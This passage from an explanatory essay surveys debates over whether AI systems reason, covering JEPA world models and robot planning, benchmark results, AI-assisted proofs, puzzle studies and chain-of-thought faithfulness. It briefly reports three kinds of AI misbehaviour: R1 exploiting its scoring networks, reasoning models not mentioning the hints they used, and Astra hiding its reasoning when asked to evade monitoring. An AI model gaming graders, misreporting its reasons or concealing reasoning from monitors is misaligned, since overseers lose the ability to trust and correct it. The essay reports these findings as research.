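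2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second encoder turns the whole clip, including the hidden blocks, into vectors.
4. A predictor receives the vectors of the visible blocks and the positions of the hidden ones, and estimates the vectors of the hidden blocks.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

error = | predictor(encoder₁(visible blocks), positions) − encoder₂(whole clip) |

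The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, here only for the hidden blocks. Hiding the later part of the clip makes the program predict the future instead of a gap. The encoders can ignore the leaves, since including unpredictable details only adds to the error.

But the encoders could also ignore everything. If both turned every video into a row of zeros, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing, which researchers call collapse. To prevent it, V-JEPA 2 sets the second encoder's connection strengths to a running average of the first encoder's past ones, instead of letting the training algorithm adjust them directly. The system therefore can't reduce the error by moving the target towards its own guess. The row of zeros would still have no error, but in practice training doesn't end up there.

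An encoding can avoid collapse and still be unhelpful for planning. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that an encoding may record an object's position and orientation accurately even though these barely affect the distance between two encodings. A planner that relies on this distance would then treat an upright cup and an upside-down one as nearly the same. The researchers got better plans by training the distances to match differences in the features that matter for the task, which requires someone to know what those features are.

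### Planning inside the model

A system trained only on videos hasn't learned what its own movements do. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm that people steered remotely. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the next encoding from the current encoding, the arm's position and a movement. The data included both successful and failed attempts, with no labels to tell them apart.

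To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner encodes this picture and the current camera image, tries out sequences of movements in the model, and scores each one by how far its predicted encoding is from the goal. Suppose an encoding had only two numbers and the goal was (6, 4):

| Sequence tried in the model | Predicted encoding | Cost |
|---|---|---|
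| Reach, close the gripper, lift | (5, 4) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Reach, lift, close the gripper | (6, 1) | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Lift, close the gripper, reach | (2, 0) | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The planner would choose the first sequence. In practice it starts with hundreds of random sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats this several times. The robot then makes only the first movement, takes another picture and plans again, so it can correct for a wrong prediction at the next step.

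The model learns about actions from recorded choices, which raises the same problem as the hospital example. The people steering the arm, like the doctors, looked before they acted. If they closed the gripper only when it was around the cup, the recordings contain few examples of what happens when it closes elsewhere. The camera image shows most of what guided the operators, which reduces the problem, but the model's predictions may still be poor for movements that a sensible operator wouldn't make.

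### Results on robots

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on arms in two laboratories that don't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a network that learned to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure covers 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory:

| | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Pick up and place cup | Pick up and place box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 15% | 0% | 15% | 10% |
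| V-JEPA 2-AC | 65% | 25% | 80% | 65% |

Researchers in one of the laboratories also tried planning with Cosmos, which generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per movement, although it considered ten times as many candidates. These results are good evidence for predicting encodings instead of pixels.

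The results provide less evidence about long-range planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and the system switched between them on a fixed schedule. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners planned only one movement ahead. People had therefore largely divided the task into steps themselves, which is the part that most resembles explicit reasoning. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

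The newest successor needs less help. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of video with matching records of actions. Their planner receives only a picture of the final result. They also tested two vision-language-action models:

| | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
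| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The comparison is rough, because a picture and a written instruction specify a task differently and the vision-language-action models had extra training on this type of robot. Zholus and colleagues suspect that those models failed at lifting partly because their robot data rarely contained the word "lift". The models still did better on the longest task, and models of this kind usually start from a network trained on images and text. "Completely helpless" is therefore too strong a description of systems that build on language.

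RoboJEPA also improved predictably with scale. In simulation, it could control the arm after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, avoid obstacles after about 10²¹, and push an object successfully after about 10²². So LeCun's architecture, like the language models he criticises, seems to gain abilities with more training. But Zholus and colleagues think they have nearly exhausted their data, and that further progress will probably need more varied robot recordings. Video is plentiful, but few recordings include data on the robot's actions.

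Planning for distant goals is still difficult. *V-JEPA 2* reports that the model's predictions get worse the further ahead they extend, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible movements per step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10 billion of ten. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that such a model can guide planning only if the goal is close to the end of the sequence it predicts. Extending the predicted sequence all the way to the goal increased the model's useful range to at least twenty steps.

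### Finding an answer by lowering a score

The robot's planner is an example of energy-based reasoning. An energy function takes a question and a possible answer and returns a number, called the energy, which is low if the answer fits the question. The system reasons by searching for the answer with the lowest energy.

Suppose the task is to find two numbers that add up to 10 and differ by 4. A suitable energy function is

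energy = (x + y − 10)² + (x − y − 4)²

The guess x = 5, y = 5 has an energy of 16. Moving both numbers in the direction that lowers the energy fastest might give 6 and 4, with an energy of 4, then 6.5 and 3.5, with an energy of 1. The search approaches 7 and 3, where the energy is zero. It can revise the whole answer at every step, while a language model can't change a word it has already written.

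Choosing one word at a time can also miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives one opening word a probability of 0.6 and its most likely continuation 0.5, and gives another opening word 0.4 and its most likely continuation 0.9. A program that always picks the most likely next word takes the first opening and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the other answer has probability 0.36. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) describes this weakness and treats the language model as an energy function. This suggests that LeCun's objection is mainly to how language models search for answers, which engineers can change without replacing the model.

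The main difficulty is getting a good energy function. In the example, the equations supply it. For a medical or legal question, a network would have to learn it, and a thorough search would then find any wrong answers to which the network assigns low energy. DeepSeek-AI had a similar problem when R1 learned to exploit the networks that scored its answers.

In January 2026 LeCun joined Logical Intelligence, a company that works on reasoning. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus took this as a sign that LeCun had come to support such approaches, and described the company as apparently neurosymbolic, with a focus on reasoning and world models. This is a critic's interpretation of an announcement, not evidence of how well the company's method works. Energy-based reasoning need not be neurosymbolic, because an energy function can be an ordinary trained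 network, although it can also contain exact rules, as the equations above do.

LeCun is also executive chairman of AMI Labs, the company he founded in Paris after leaving Meta. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, co-wrote *V-JEPA 2*. AMI has a partnership with Nabla, a digital health company, but AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't have a product in three months. LeCun expects at best to be on a good path to human-level intelligence within five years. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes AMI as secretive about its advances, so the public evidence for his approach still comes mostly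 from Meta.

### Whether errors must accumulate

In 2023 LeCun argued that language models were doomed because their errors compound, much as d'Avila Garcez argues about steps of reasoning. If each token independently has a probability e of being a mistake, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains none is

P(no mistake) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Even if only one token in a thousand is wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing no mistakes. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and still get the right answer, so something in the argument must be wrong.

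It takes no account of self-correction, which R1 learned in training. Suppose that a model on the right track has a probability e of leaving it at each token, and that a model on the wrong track has a probability c of noticing and returning. Then

P(on track after n tokens) = c/(c + e) + e/(c + e) × (1 − c − e)ⁿ

If c is zero, this is LeCun's formula. With e = 0.01, the results are:

| Chance of recovering at each token | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
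|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

If a model has any fixed chance of recovering from a mistake, its success rate levels off instead of falling to zero. The level depends on how well the model detects its mistakes.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the assumption that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that the rest are nearly always correct. But if 90 tokens in every thousand each carry a 1% risk of error, the chance of writing a thousand tokens without a mistake is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, and it still falls exponentially with length. Their argument therefore also depends on their hypothesis that the number of these critical tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they haven't measured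 directly.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, in which case LeCun's formula is too optimistic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At each turn it gets a word and adds that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, and larger models were affected at least as much.

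Reasoning models mostly didn't show this effect. Given many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed to complete even four steps, while R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. So errors build up in some language models, but writing one token at a time doesn't make this inevitable. Errors also build up in a world model that feeds each prediction into the next, and LeCun's robots deal with this by observing their surroundings again after every movement.

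### Learning from the consequences of action

Sutton, who objects to hand-made symbols, also objects to starting with language models. A language model learns to write what a person would have written. If it learns to explain how to repair a bicycle, its training does not depend on whether the bicycle works afterwards. Sutton thinks an intelligent system should have goals, act on the world, and learn from what happens.

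The history of computer Go supports him. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and it won by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is a favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules always determine the winner.

LeCun shares Sutton's emphasis on predicting the effects of actions, and *V-JEPA 2* cites Sutton's early work on it. But the model's encoder learned by watching video, and its predictor learned from movements that people had chosen. If the robot arm drops a cup, the system plans again with the same model and doesn't learn from the failure. R1 is closer to what Sutton wants in this respect, because it learned from its own right and wrong answers, though only after it had learned from human text. A robot that learned entirely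 from its own actions would have to fail many times, and LeCun hopes to avoid most of those failures by letting it learn from watching first.

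## Do the models' written steps amount to reasoning?

Nobody graded the steps in R1's answers, so training would have rewarded any text that tended to lead to a correct result. A chain of thought can therefore read like reasoning without being reasoning. People who think trained networks already reason believe the steps carry out general procedures that work on every problem of a given kind. Marcus and other critics believe the steps follow patterns from similar problems, and that these patterns match a real procedure only when a problem is close to the training examples.

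Imagine two pupils who both get their sums right. Ana adds column by column and carries, while Bo has seen millions of sums and has a very good feel for what the answer should look like. They do equally well on ordinary tests, but harder, altered or new problems might reveal the difference. With fifty-digit numbers, Ana makes an occasional slip, but Bo can't find the answer. If the teacher changes the numbers or turns the sum into a story about unicorns, Ana does as well as before and Bo may not. If a problem needs a method neither has seen, Ana can at least try to build one from procedures she knows.

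In real tests, though, Ana can fail because she runs out of paper, and Bo can pass because the "new" test closely resembles the old ones. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether they failed a test because they ran out of room to write, or passed one because it resembled their training data.

### Problems without published solutions

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. The answers are known, but Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private, so a model can't simply have read the solutions online.

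QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at about 5% when the benchmark appeared in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the corrected set and that Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, scored 97.6%. Astra's score would correspond to solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

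Part of this rise came from correcting errors, which affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch. A model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer on file is wrong. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, so it could have trained its models on them. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the model had memorised the answers.

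Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the test with coloured grids, also rose. In October 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model scored 8%, higher than most language models. By September 2026 OpenAI's table listed Astra at 95.0%, and Sol and three of Anthropic's Claude models between 89.2% and 92.5%.

These results count against the critics' strong claim that models fail once the solution isn't in their training data. They don't rule out a weaker version, because a new problem can still be a combination of familiar techniques, and companies can train on any number of puzzles in the ARC format. But Bengio, LeCun and Hinton said in 2021 that deep learning was bad at recombining familiar pieces for an unfamiliar case.

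### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and how to win, and the score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the program that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves.

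With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what this meant for Sol. After every move the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

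| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same network, so it can evidently work out the rules of these games, but it is much worse at keeping track of them when it has only its own notes. This fits the theorems on chain of thought, in which the written text serves as the model's memory. Human players keep their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and uses it to compare companies' models on equal terms.

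The bottom row is odd because Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. That is higher than its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Perhaps most of the benefit came from the better record of past moves. OpenAI's own experiment doesn't settle this, because the threefold improvement in its headline, from 13.3% to 38.3% for Sol on the public games, came from changing both settings together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

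With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Trial and error would have taken many more. Its visible notes suggest how it played. It invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms, and wrote the mechanics down as logical rules. When another harness let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

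This result doesn't fully support either camp. Marcus thinks engineers must build symbols into a model, and nobody did that here, but the model did its best work with explicit symbols, which is roughly what he would expect. The games are also more orderly than most real situations, since the same action always has the same effect and every game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

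### Unsolved problems in mathematics

No model can have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic staff announced a series of such solutions, which outsiders have checked to very different degrees:

| Result | Announced | State of checking by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean accepts the code, but the code and the paper don't match |
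| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions; Exponential Time Hypothesis false (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | The communities behind Lean certified both statement and proof |
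| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | A numerical certificate that the proof needs was still unreleased |

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, the language in which AlphaProof writes its proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, reports that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*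 (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found no assumptions in it beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* later reported that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed that either of the 20 November proofs addresses the right problem. This seems to be wrong for the Riemann hypothesis, because the Lean and Mathlib communities had already made the comparison.

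OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is less clear. The equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* says the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper, so verifying the code doesn't verify the paper's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

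If explicit reasoning means reaching an answer through steps that someone can check, the Riemann proof qualifies more clearly than almost anything a human has written. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, so text that merely resembled a proof would fail. But Lean checks only the finished proof, and the model could have produced thousands of bad arguments before reaching it. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran some 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates would cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. People also contributed. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, before Claude supplied key steps that he says he hasn't yet mastered. He and Tristan Buckmaster were also closing in on Navier–Stokes before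 OpenAI started. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew of their approach, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

Announcements like these also leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore gave five models the same 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, which Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and had to deliver a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that with further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in all, at a cost of over $220,000. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four, but solved problem 548 in only one of three.

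The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary research. An earlier AI proof about an Erdős problem took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that could simply be cited in the prose version. Even so, the 3% result is a useful correction to the headlines. It shows that a model can sometimes reason its way to something new but, at least on a $300 budget, still can't on most problems of this calibre.

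### Longer versions of the same puzzle

The critics' best-known evidence came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places; River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there; and Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The paper tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering, and compared R1 and Claude with their counterparts that answer directly.

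On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, but the reasoning models were ahead on moderately hard ones. Every model failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect with five disks and fell steeply at about eight, and the model had failed by ten. The reasoning models also wrote shorter chains as they approached collapse, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

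The collapse looks less mysterious once you count the moves. A tower of N disks needs 2^N − 1 of them, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. If errors are independent, LeCun's formula for tokens also gives the chance of getting every move right:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
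| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would fail nearly two times in three, even if it had learned the procedure perfectly. At 99% accuracy, its success rate would drop from about 73% with five disks to about 8% with eight. Complete failure on a long puzzle is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned the general procedure.

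Careless execution doesn't explain why models write less as a puzzle gets harder, or why Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, where it failed at a version that needs just 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen far fewer examples of River Crossing, and a model that relies on patterns would be expected to do worse on a less familiar puzzle. But River Crossing also requires searching among possible crossings, while the Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a simple recipe.

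In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as co-author, Alex Lawsen replied that some of the failures were artefacts of the test. The models had a limit on how much they could write, and sometimes stopped before reaching it, writing that the pattern continued. When asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they wrote one. The test also marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, a puzzle that has no solution.

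The last point is correct, but it can't explain the failures with three pairs. The output limit also seems too high to explain the failures with ten disks. At roughly ten tokens a move, 1,023 moves take about 10,000 tokens, and Claude could write 64,000. The limit should only become a problem at 12 or 13 disks. The program shows that the model can state the general procedure, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and the model has surely seen the solution many times.

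A replication from July 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, partly supported both sides. Reasoning models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs when tested only on solvable versions. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages.

In 2026 researchers tried to find out which part of the task models get wrong. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt and requires the model to write each move and the resulting position, without tools. A model that picks the wrong disk has misapplied the strategy, while one that picks the right disk but records it on the wrong peg has made a bookkeeping error. The paper also describes a version in which the model sees only the current position and makes one move. This removes the clutter of a long history,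 but also the record that would let the model notice an earlier mistake. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) extends Apple's method for generating Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

Newer models are much better at long, tedious sequences of steps. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 kept a running total for twice as many steps as the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, though the steps were simpler. At frame 708 of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra was still recording the turn, its position and the direction it was facing. So the point at which the models Apple tested collapsed probably reflects the limitations of early-2025 models more than a limit on written reasoning itself.

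### The same logic with different content

A general procedure should work equally well whether a problem is about apples or pears. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by several of the same Apple researchers, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Scores usually fell when only the numbers changed. They fell much further, by up to 65% for the weakest models, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days and five of them are a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

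SemEval-2026, a set of shared challenges for language researchers, included a similar test using logic. It has 960 syllogisms, some with believable content and some with absurd content. An example of a valid but absurd argument is that if all humans are made of glass, and everything made of glass is indestructible, then some indestructible things are humans. A system that judges only the logic would do equally well on both kinds. The organisers measure the influence of believability as a "content effect", where zero means none.

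In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) tested three models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B, each with four kinds of prompt. In a representative trial, accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 89.0%, and the content effect from 3.49 to 13.71. Written reasoning didn't reliably help. For Maverick, adding step-by-step explanations to the worked examples raised the content effect from 3.83 to 10.11.

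A vote among five combinations of model and prompt did better, as the first row shows:

| Method | Valid, believable | Valid, absurd | Invalid, believable | Invalid, absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Vote, with a logic solver for 3–2 splits | 95.6% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Logic solver alone | 50.5% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

The vote accepted valid arguments about as often when they were silly as when they were sensible, but it was slightly worse at rejecting invalid arguments when their conclusions were believable. Adding a solver helped when the vote was close. The solver did badly on its own because a language model had to translate the arguments first, and translation mistakes usually made valid arguments look invalid.

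Akinfaderin and Diallo cite an earlier study that may explain this mixture. It found a circuit in language models that handles syllogisms by suppressing the middle term, such as "made of glass", which links the two premises but doesn't belong in the conclusion. The circuit works on the form of the argument, but parts of the network that encode beliefs about the world interfere with it. If that is right, the models have something like a general procedure and also something like the patterns the critics describe, and their answers depend on both. People are also biased towards believable conclusions, so this bias alone doesn't show that a system doesn't reason.

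The models in this test are well behind the best commercial ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo also left out two OpenAI models with downloadable weights because they scored poorly in preliminary trials. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model like Astra would do.

### Whether the answer depends on the steps

A model might write sensible steps but get its answer some other way. Researchers can test this by editing the steps. Suppose a model's chain of thought for 17 × 24 adds 340 and 68, and a researcher changes 340 to 350 and lets the model finish. If it answers 418, it used the written number. If it still answers 408, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the steps or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a good reasoner would.

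In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' answers depend on their written steps. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded the steps, or replaced them with meaningless filler. Cutting the chain short often changed the model's answer on algebra problems but rarely on easy science questions. Filler didn't improve the answers, so any benefit came from the content of the steps and not just from the extra computation. On most tasks, larger models depended on their written steps less than smaller ones.

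That is roughly what the theorems on transformers suggest, since a model with more layers can do more before it writes anything down. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how well frontier models do without a chain of thought on tasks graded by how long they take a person. One task, the Tower of London, requires the model to rearrange three coloured balls on pegs in the fewest possible moves, which range from one to seven. Harder versions need deeper look-ahead, and the paper estimates that people take between 1.2 and 46.2 seconds to plan their moves.

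A model can also depend on its steps and still misreport its reasons. Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found something similar with multiple-choice questions about what other people believe or want. Reasoning models often started from one of the options and looked for a justification. Making them reason first and then match their conclusion to the options reduced the problem. Longer chains of reasoning were also associated with more failures on these questions, and limiting their length helped.

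These findings are evidence against taking a chain of thought at face value. They don't show that the written steps never contribute to the answer, because the same model may need them for a long calculation but write them after it has already reached the answer to an easy question. OpenAI's tests of Astra are consistent with this. When asked to evade monitoring, Astra was better than Sol at hiding its reasoning, which OpenAI attributes partly to its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed.

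## Can causal understanding come from text and prediction?

A model can get every written step right and still give a doctor bad advice. In the hospital example, it could add up the records correctly but conclude that a helpful drug does harm. Some researchers think no amount of training on text can fix this kind of mistake.

One argument is that observations alone don't settle questions about interventions, and that language models learn only from observations, namely the text they are trained to predict. It would follow that such models can repeat causal statements people have written down but can't work out new ones.

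### What observations leave open

A proof supports the first premise. In 2022 Elias Bareinboim, a former student of Pearl's, and several colleagues published the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. For almost all causal systems that could link a given set of variables, someone who knew everything an observer could see would still be unable to answer some question about interventions, and someone who knew the result of every intervention would still be unable to answer some counterfactual question. "Almost all" means, roughly, that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

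The hospital's records show how much stays open. Of the 1,000 patients, 500 took the drug, and 290 of those recovered. If everyone had taken it, the same 290 would have recovered, but the other 500 patients might all have recovered too, or none of them might have. This gives limits on the recovery rate if everyone takes the drug, and the same reasoning gives limits if nobody does:

0.29 ≤ P(recovery | do(drug)) ≤ 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.79

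0.36 ≤ P(recovery | do(no drug)) ≤ 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.86

So the drug could lower the recovery rate by as much as 57 percentage points or raise it by as much as 43. Data from more patients wouldn't narrow this range. Without further assumptions, the range for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

But the theorem covers only a learner that has nothing except observations. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke, by combining observations with other knowledge, such as what tobacco smoke does to tissue. The theorem also states only that at least one question about interventions stays open, so many others may still be answerable.

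### Whether text is only observation

The second premise is weaker. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" and proposed an explanation for why the models often answer causal questions correctly. In their account, an encyclopaedia explains that air gets colder with altitude, and the model learns which words occur together. When someone asks whether altitude affects temperature, the model answers from a correlation between sentences and needs no data about mountains.

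That explanation still allows a model to learn a lot about causation from text. In the hospital example, the hierarchy theorem applies to data on drugs, severity and recovery. A language model's data are sentences, some of which report interventions. If a trial report gives recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 60% without it, then a model that predicts the report well has learned P(recovery | do(drug)). Other people carried out the intervention, but that is also true of nearly everything a medical student knows. Text also contains causal explanations and worked calculations, from which a model might learn methods as well as facts.

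The premise also fits today's systems less well than it fit those of 2020. R1 learned partly from the results of running code it had written. A coding agent changes one line of a program and observes the result, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

Text is still a skewed source, because people write about the causes they have noticed and rarely list pairs of unrelated events. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) suggests that this may explain why GPT models tended to report causal links where there were none. In another study, Qwen models had the opposite fault, often answering that they had too little information to infer a cause when the passage contained enough.

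### Learning to experiment by watching

A learner that can't answer a question from observations could answer it with an experiment, if it knew how to run one. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a network trained only on recordings can learn to run experiments.

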